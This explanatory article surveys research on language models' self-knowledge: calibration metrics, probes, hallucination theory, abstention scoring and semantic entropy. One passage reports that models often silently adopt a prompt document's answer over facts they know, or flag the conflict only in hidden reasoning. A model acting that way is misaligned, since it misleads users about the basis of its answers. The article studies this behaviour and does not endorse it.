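# Can a language model tell what it has learned apart from what it merely read?

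## What it means for a model to know what it knows

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by using these probabilities to pick one word after another. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also give false answers in the same even tone, an error researchers call hallucination. Machine learning, psychology and the philosophy of knowledge all bear on whether a model has any usable information about which of its answers are right and where they came from.

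Suppose a user asks a model for Marie Curie's birthplace. The model answers "Warsaw", which is correct and appears on many web pages. The user then asks for the birthplace of a minor Belgian botanist of the 1840s, who has a four-line entry in one regional dictionary. The model can name a plausible Belgian town as fluently as it named Warsaw, though "I don't know" would serve the user better. Finally, the user pastes in a biographical sketch that gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace, and asks again where she was born.

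The botanist example concerns whether a model can tell what it knows from what it does not. The pasted sketch concerns whether it can distinguish between what it remembers from training and what is in its prompt. The case is harder if the Kraków error appears on a few hundred web pages in the training text. The prompt then creates no conflict, and the model would have to separate a well-founded fact from a sentence that merely happened to be in its training data.

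### Weights and prompt

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes a training process with two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text that often contains trillions of them. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give the token that came next a higher probability. It maximizes the sum, over all positions i, of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of preceding tokens the model uses and Θ stands for the weights. True and false sentences enter this sum in the same way. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it first on examples of good answers, then on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better.

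A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights without help from the prompt. Contextual knowledge is information in the prompt or conversation, and an ordinary conversation does not change the weights. The knowledge boundary is the line between questions a model can answer correctly from its weights and those it cannot. "Warsaw" is parametric, "Kraków" in the pasted sketch is contextual, and questions about the botanist probably lie beyond the boundary.

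Neither a model's memory nor its prompt should always take precedence. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training ended while Argentina were still football world champions. A sentence in the prompt about Spain's victory in the 2026 final ought to override the model's memory, but a planted falsehood ought not to. The researchers gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, but changing only the wording of the question could shift the share of memorized answers by as much as 95 percentage points. The researchers also asked the questions without the false statement. This check matters in any such experiment, because a model that answers "London" has overridden its own knowledge only if it would otherwise have answered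 "Warsaw". Some small models had followed the prompt about who wrote a book because they had no author in memory.

### Knowing, having seen, believing

One right answer is weak evidence of knowledge, since a model picks its words partly at random and may answer differently next time. Rewording the prompt can also change the answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a reworded version with Hamburg.

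Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, address both worries with a rule. For each fact, they write four questions, two in each direction. For example, two might ask where a band played its first concert, and two might ask which band played its first concert at that club. They collect eight answers to each question and count the fact as known if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right on each of the four. A good working definition, then, is that a model knows X if its answers are mostly correct across repeated samples and rewordings.

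Calderon and colleagues set a looser standard for what they call encoding. The model sees the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear, and must answer correctly most of the time on only one of two tasks, completing the sentence or answering a question placed after the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet they failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from little-read pages, compared with 84.6% from popular ones. So a wrong answer about the botanist would not prove that the weights contain no information about him, and the knowledge boundary depends on how one asks and how long the model may think. Across the 13 models studied,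 phrasing by itself made no significant difference, but the direction of the question did. The Berlin and Hamburg kind of inconsistency may have become a minor problem for plain questions without a misleading prompt.

A model can have seen a sentence without knowing the fact it states. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) say that a model knows Paris is the capital of France if it can apply that fact flexibly, and has memorized it if it can only reproduce the exact sentence. To distinguish the two, they trained small models on invented biographies, then tested them on the same people using sentence patterns the models had not seen for those people.

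The difference between belief and knowledge matters more for self-knowledge. For Fierro and colleagues, a model believes a statement if it gives it high confidence relative to the alternatives, and the statement must also be true to count as knowledge. A model that had thoroughly absorbed the Kraków error would believe it just as it might have believed the truth, and an instrument that measures only the strength of belief would give the same reading in both cases. Many philosophers require more than true belief, because a belief can be true by luck. Some require a justification, and others require that the belief come from a process aimed at truth. Fierro and colleagues retell the case of a man who mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because there is another animal, a real sheep, out of his sight. Similarly, a model that gives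 "Warsaw" as the birthplace of every Polish scientist is right about Curie on every sample and every rewording of the question. Calderon and colleagues guard against this by selecting facts that are hard to guess, but a behavioural definition cannot rule out lucky answers entirely.

### Scoring confidence

To find out whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, researchers need to measure its confidence. They can do this in several ways, which often give conflicting results. They can take the probability the model gives to its answer. They can ask the model for a stated confidence, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". They can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, which is called output consistency.

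A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The table below shows an invented example in which models A and B give the same ten answers, six of them right, but A's confidence varies and B's is always 60%.

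| Answer | Outcome | Confidence of A | Squared error of A | Confidence of B | Squared error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 5 | wrong | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 6 | right | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 7 | wrong | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.36 |
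| 8 | right | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 9 | wrong | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 10 | wrong | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration by grouping answers of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the answers. Model A is right on four of its five 90% answers (a gap of 0.10), one of its two 50% answers (no gap) and one of its three 20% answers (a gap of 0.13). Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.09. Model B has one group, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its ECE is a perfect 0.

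AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Model A scores 17.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.73. Model B ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

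Model B is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidences can't show which answers are wrong because all ten are 60%. If a user accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence, they get five answers from A, four of them correct, but any threshold accepts either all of B's answers or none. Poor calibration with useful ranking is a milder fault because rescaling can fix it, while no rescaling can make B's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, halving all of A's confidences raises its ECE to about 0.30 but leaves its AUROC at 0.73, and anyone who notices the pattern can correct the numbers by doubling them.

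The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Model A gets 0.207 and B gets 0.24. The score has three terms. The first depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. The second is the average squared calibration gap, which is added (0.010 for A, 0 for B). The third is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is subtracted (0.043 for A, 0 for B). Sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy therefore improves the score, and for A this improvement is larger than the penalty for miscalibration.

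Ten answers are far too few for a real test, because changing one outcome among the 90% answers would move that group's accuracy by 20 points. ECE also depends on how one groups the answers. A study that reports only ECE doesn't show whether its model resembles B.

Counting pairs can also define knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) collect many candidate answers to one question and define the model's knowledge of that question as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. This is close to AUROC, except that the candidates all answer the same question. The definition works with any scoring method, so it can be used to compare the knowledge revealed by a model's output probabilities with that revealed by its internal computations.

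### Hidden states, probes and steering

A model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token position. This list is called a hidden state. Later layers build on the hidden states of earlier ones, and the model turns the last layer's state into probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the numbers in a model's hidden state. To look for a sign that the model knows an answer, a researcher runs the model on, say, 2,000 questions, saves the hidden state at the end of each question, and labels each state by whether the model went on to answer correctly. A linear probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a coefficient, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability. Training finds the coefficients that best reproduce the labels. The researcher then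 tests the probe on questions not used in training. If it does well on those, the hidden states contain something that correlates with correct answers.

What a probe detects in the hidden state may have no influence on the model. Researchers can test this by intervening, most simply through steering. They choose a direction v, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, such as the probe's coefficients. They then replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and let the later layers run as usual. If adding the direction makes the model answer questions it had declined, and subtracting it makes the model decline questions it had answered, the direction probably plays a part in the decision to answer or decline.

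### Present, used, reported

"The model knows that it doesn't know" can mean that the information is present in the hidden states, that the model uses it to produce its answer, or that the model reports it to the user. Each claim needs its own evidence. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, an intervention that changes behaviour is evidence that the model uses it, and checking a report requires comparing the model's words with the facts. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, and that a model may not use information that a probe can decode.

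Othello-GPT illustrates how a model can use information it cannot report. Researchers trained this small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and never showed it a board. Probes recovered the position of the pieces from its hidden states. When researchers edited that internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. It had no way to describe the board, since it could output only moves.

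A model can hold the answer to a factual question without expressing it. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open-weight models of 2024 (models whose weights anyone can download). For 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the right answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, so some of its success may reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model knew.

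The Kraków case shows that what a model reports can differ from what it uses. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models had repeatedly got right on their own. On most of the question sets, the models usually adopted the document's answer. Only about a third of all responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their written reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in the explanation meant for the user. Sometimes a model flagged the conflict and then gave the document's answer anyway. Luo and colleagues call the most common failure silent adoption, and say that in these cases the model never registers the conflict. That claim goes further than their evidence, which consists of text, because a model's hidden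 states could register a conflict that its text never mentions.

### Metacognition and source monitoring

Psychologists studied these problems in people long before language models existed. They use the term metacognition for how people assess and regulate their own thinking, and usually divide it into monitoring (judging how sure you are) and control (deciding whether to answer, check or give up). In a model, giving a confidence score is a form of monitoring, and declining to answer, called abstention, is a form of control. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

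Judging where a memory came from is called source monitoring, and the standard account of it is Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993). People do it when they work out whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry of the same title that people infer a memory's source from its contents, because memories carry no label naming it. A memory rich in sights and sounds probably comes from something that happened, and one with traces of mental effort probably comes from imagination. Telling these two apart is called reality monitoring. Most source judgements are quick, and they go wrong when sources resemble each other. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it at the time.

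Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) note in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that people can recognize an item from fairly incomplete information but need more to name its source. A language model can similarly produce a correct fact without being able to identify its source, and researchers have adapted reality-monitoring tests to look for this failure. However, the model's two possible sources leave very different traces. A document in the prompt remains available word for word while the model writes its answer, whereas pretraining text leaves only adjusted weights, with no record of which pages changed them.

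## What the theory of training predicts about guessing

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and good prediction requires accurate probabilities. A model that predicts well therefore has some information about what it doesn't know, yet the same training leads it to make things up. Theoretical work since 2023 explains why and, for some kinds of fact, quantifies how often this happens.

### Why prediction leads to calibrated guesses

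Suppose 70% of the training sentences with a certain opening continue with "Warsaw" and 30% with "Kraków", and nothing in the opening shows which will come next. The model's loss on each sentence is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when its probabilities match these frequencies. If it gives "Warsaw" 90% instead, the average rises to 0.76, because the loss on each "Kraków" sentence is much higher.

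Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalize this argument. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare these texts' share of the model's output with their share of the training distribution. If the two shares differ by δ, scaling the whole group's probabilities up or down would lower the loss. Training should therefore make δ small in any model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have it.

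Suppose the model has to complete a sentence about the Belgian botanist's birthday but has never seen the date. It can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 days. This spread accurately represents its ignorance, but the model produces text by picking one date from it, and that date will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

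A language model outputs "I don't know" only if those words are a likely continuation, and people who write biographical dictionaries rarely stop mid-sentence to admit ignorance. Adding such admissions to the training text helps less than one might expect, because the model learns how often writers make them. If 10% of the texts that mention a botanist's birthday describe the date as unknown, a calibrated model will output "unknown" 10% of the time and a date the other 90%, whether or not the correct date was in its training text.

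### Counting the facts a model never saw

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum error rate for what they call arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't work these out from a rule, whereas it could learn to judge an inequality like 572 < 120523 without having seen it. The minimum depends on how many arbitrary facts are missing from the training text.

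Nobody can directly count the facts missing from the training text, but a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once. If a statement picked at random from the text had arrived last, its fact would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the text. The share of statements whose fact appears exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will contain a new fact.

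For example, if the training text contains ten birthday statements, five about Einstein, three about Curie and one each about two obscure people, then two of the ten are once-seen. The rate is 20%, even though those two statements concern half of the people. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same rate in a billion statements would mean that about 20% of further birthday statements concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. About 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates will then also concern such people. It will get one in 365 of those right by luck, so just under 20% of all its birthday statements will be false.

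Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and may abstain. With N training examples, a once-seen rate sr and 364 wrong dates per person, their theorem gives, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a perfectly calibrated model with sr = 20%, this guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% when N is a billion, but only about 8% when N is a million. The paper also constructs a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20%, so no one could prove a much higher minimum.

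The proof compares generating statements with judging them. The judging test mixes true statements from the training distribution with an equal number of random false ones, and the model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Ignoring small terms, the model's error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate when judging. If it accepts a false statement, it would also generate that statement fairly often. If it rejects true statements, it has given them low probability. A calibrated model must generate low-probability statements as often as they occur in real text, but the true ones are too few to account for much of that output, so most of it is false. The model judges birthdays it has never seen no better than chance, so it is wrong half the time. Doubling that means its error rate when generating is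 at least the share of facts that are unseen, again ignoring small terms.

The theorem uses facts that appear once in the training text only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. It does not imply that models get a fact wrong because it appeared only once. The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct gives every birthday in its training text correctly, including those that appear once, and makes errors only about people whose birthdays are missing. If the botanist's dictionary entry was in the training text, the theorem gives no reason to expect a mistake about him.

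*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the prediction in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once.

### How arbitrary are real facts?

The proof requires unseen facts to be unpredictable. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state the assumption that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but doubtful for birthplaces, since a Belgian surname makes a Belgian town more likely.

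Kalai and Vempala anticipated the objection and proved a version of their bound that lets some unseen statements be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The guaranteed error rate falls as r grows. They concede that r would be far too large for the bound to be useful when people eat the same lunch every day, and that a model might learn such habits and hallucinate less. They also assume that each document contains at most one fact, and acknowledge that the minimum error rate might be lower for real text, where facts overlap and come in groups. The bound is therefore most convincing for dates and identification numbers.

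The theory also assumes error-free training text. Das and Srivastava point out that the framework has no independent notion of truth, because a "fact" is any statement with a non-zero chance of appearing in the source of the training text. If that source repeated the error about Curie's birthplace, "Kraków" would count as a fact, and a model that repeated it would not count as hallucinating. The theorem concerns the difference between what a model has seen and what it hasn't, so it can't help separate well-founded knowledge from text that merely happened to be in the training data.

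Invented references are the hardest case for the theory to explain. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Books and articles usually appear many times, in publication lists, on authors' web pages and in other works, so few should be seen only once in training, and the once-seen bound should be close to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reply in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that the theorem gives only a minimum, and that these errors may arise because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their reply is sound, but it means the once-seen bound does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

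### Facts read but not fully stored

Limited memory may explain guessing better. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, remove the problem of unseen facts by counting every statement outside the training set as false. Their idealized model only has to recognize the facts it was given among a vastly larger number of plausible statements. It has a limited number of bits to store those facts and gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1.

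Guo and Li prove that, under the logarithmic loss, a model short of memory does best by giving high confidence to every fact and exactly the same confidence to some false statements, while giving the other false statements zero. If a fraction ε of false statements gets this high confidence, the model needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for one false statement in 100 and 10 bits for one in 1,000. Each halving of ε adds one bit per fact.

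Even if a model wrongly accepts only one in 1,000 of ten million possible phone numbers, about 10,000 wrong numbers for each person will look as certain as the right one. Guo and Li found the predicted tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in pretrained models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs (book identification numbers).

This is a more serious problem for self-knowledge than missing facts. A calibrated model can still give nearly all its probability to a birthday it has seen and 1/365 to each possible date for one it hasn't, so its probabilities would show which birthdays it knows. In Guo and Li's setting, the model is as confident in some falsehoods as it is in facts, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Real models differ from this ideal because they can use patterns in names and dates, but developers can't assume that a model will have low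 confidence whenever it is wrong.

### Why abstention remains possible

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The theorem does not cover this program because it abstains far more often than the writers of ordinary text do, which makes it badly calibrated as a predictor of that text. The bound applies to calibrated base models, even if they sometimes abstain, and post-training can move a model away from this kind of calibration.

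"Calibration" here means how closely a model's output matches the distribution of the training text. An assistant could depart from that distribution to avoid hallucinating and still report its confidence accurately. For example, it could decline to name the botanist's birthday and say that any guess would have a 0.3% chance of being right.

Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model with any innovation will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone can't prevent this. The proof still assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it does not apply to a model that works out new sums. For arbitrary facts, the remedy is to assert only what the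 training text contained.

Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by making their models less calibrated. They gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate. The effect was strongest where many facts appeared only once in the training data.

### When a guess pays

Whether a model should abstain depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays only when

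p > L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 0% for L = 0, 50% for L = 1 and 75% for L = 3. The table gives the expected score for answering, which the model should compare with the 0 points it gets for abstaining.

| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

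Ordinary accuracy grading sets L = 0, so even a random birthday is worth guessing. It also hides differences in self-knowledge, since models A and B from the table of ten answers in the previous section would both answer everything and score 6. With L = 3, A would give only its five 90% answers, getting four right and one wrong, and score 4 − 3 = 1. B, which is 60% confident in every answer, would always abstain and score 0.

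Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading helps hallucinations persist through post-training, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and methods. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini was therefore more accurate, although it made almost four times as many errors. With L = 1, the same answers would give o4-mini an average of −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower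 accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining.

These results show that ranking models by accuracy can put a habitual guesser above a more careful model. They don't show how much of the hallucination in released models comes from such rankings, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its answers accordingly. Developers can also use such penalties in training (discussed in a later section).

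In February 2026 they tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. When the question stated a penalty of L = 1, the safeguard raised every model's score. But stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

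## Calibration studies of answer probabilities and self-prediction

If the theory is right, a base model (one that has had pretraining but no post-training) should have fairly accurate probabilities for the next word. Experiments are needed to find out whether those probabilities help identify its wrong answers. Most later experiments build on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Anthropic studied four base models with 800 million to 52 billion weights.

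They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The model answers these with a single token, such as "B", whose probability can serve as a confidence score. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of these questions, and calibration usually improved with size. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it. This option requires a model to judge whether each of the others is true, rather than only weigh them against each other.

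### Rating a proposed answer

P(True) applies that second kind of judgement to the model's own answers. The model first answers an open question. It then receives a new prompt with the same question, its answer labelled as a "proposed answer", and two options: (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "A".

Without examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples fixed much of the miscalibration but helped AUROC less. The examples seem to have taught the models how to use the scale more than which answers were wrong.

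The researchers tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming and Lambada, a task in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right substantially more often than answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. The models also judged short answers better if they first saw five of their own attempts at the question. For example, a model might see that it had named Thomas Jefferson twice, and three other people once each, before judging whether James Monroe was the third US president. These attempts give the model some evidence of how consistent its answers are, which may be why they help.

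Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be borderline cases for it, or that it may be overconfident about them. They add that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied.

### Predicting success from the question alone

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's prediction of whether it knows the answer to a question, made before it proposes one. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They gave the model an extra output that turns the hidden state at the end of the question into a probability, and trained the whole model to predict the labels.

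On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model did on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone, then after training on every task listed except the maths word problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, wider training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
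| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking can transfer without calibration, as it did on arithmetic. After trivia training, the model was very good at separating the sums it could do from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after wider training. On the last-word task, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. A developer who chose an abstention threshold on trivia could therefore not rely on it elsewhere, though transfer improved with model size.

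P(IK) also depends on what is in the prompt. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without documents. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

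This is sensible for a score that predicts success, but it means that P(IK) measures whether the model can answer now, not whether it has learned the answer. It combines parametric and contextual knowledge into one number. A bad source may also raise it. When the researchers added hints to maths problems, misleading hints raised P(IK), though less than good ones did. A pasted sketch that gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace might well raise it too, since it offers a clear answer.

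A high P(IK) need not reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name a composite (non-prime) whole number from 1 to 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time, so its correct P(IK) would be 75%. The score might also reflect how hard a question is for any model, a possibility discussed in a later section on control experiments.

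### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence on how post-training affects calibration. On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the base version of GPT-4 had an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, it was 0.074.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage in an assistant that Anthropic trained with human feedback, and they largely corrected it on three tests by adjusting the model's probabilities with a single temperature setting of 2.5. The method divides the logarithms of the probabilities by the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes extreme probabilities more moderate. At 2.5, for example, probabilities of 97% and 3% for two options become 80% and 20%. The researchers warned that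 more intensive training might do harm that this rescaling can't undo.

Post-training also worsens calibration in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The calibration error of the answer probabilities averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models with the same plain prompt, and 0.22 when the prompt used the chat format they were trained on. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points across these three conditions. The error in chat format varied widely between models, and was 0.11 for the largest Llama and 0.42 for the smallest Gemma.

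P(True) was also less well calibrated after post-training, with an average calibration error of about 0.10 in the base models and 0.29 in the post-trained models in chat format. To test whether it matters who appears to have given the answer, the researchers placed each answer option in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model whether it was correct. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and the calibration error was 10 points higher.

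Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, but they supplied every option themselves, including the wrong ones, so the model had not chosen the answer in either case. The chat format can mark an answer as the model's own, which was not possible with Kadavath's base models, and the experiment shows that this marker alone raises confidence. P(True) is therefore better measured with the answer presented as if it came from the user.

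### Calibration over meanings

Most questions people ask are not multiple choice. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either wording alone understates its confidence that the answer is Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence in an answer's meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris. They then compared this confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

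The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. This held even for models with a billion weights or fewer, and calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. A small model can be calibrated by having low confidence on the many questions it gets wrong, even though few of its answers are worth trusting.

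Their explanation extends the previous section's argument that pretraining removes any miscalibration that a simple rescaling of probabilities would fix. Here the adjustment would raise or lower the probability of every wording of the model's most probable answer. To make this adjustment, the model must have information, before it produces the first word, about how its answers will divide among meanings. It therefore has to predict its own answers, but it doesn't need information about which one is true.

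Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment is left to make. The rest of their explanation is a conjecture. They tested it by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models, which had to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on learned this easily, which is consistent with the conjecture.

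The explanation also suggests which kinds of post-training harm calibration. It applies to training that rewards accurate prediction of text, including fine-tuning on example answers, but not to training that rewards preferred answers. The researchers compared three versions of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on examples were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on preferences between pairs of answers and was significantly miscalibrated. One family of models is weak evidence, but the result fits the broader pattern of overconfidence they found in post-trained models.

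Reasoning before answering can also make a model miscalibrated, because the model often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. On grade-school maths, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder ones. Current assistants often reason before they answer, so we can't assume that the good results for base models that answer directly apply to them.

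### Semantic entropy

Sampling can also show when a model is likely to be wrong, even if its confidence is not calibrated. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a score called semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a test for hallucinations. It takes three steps:

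1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this comparison.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

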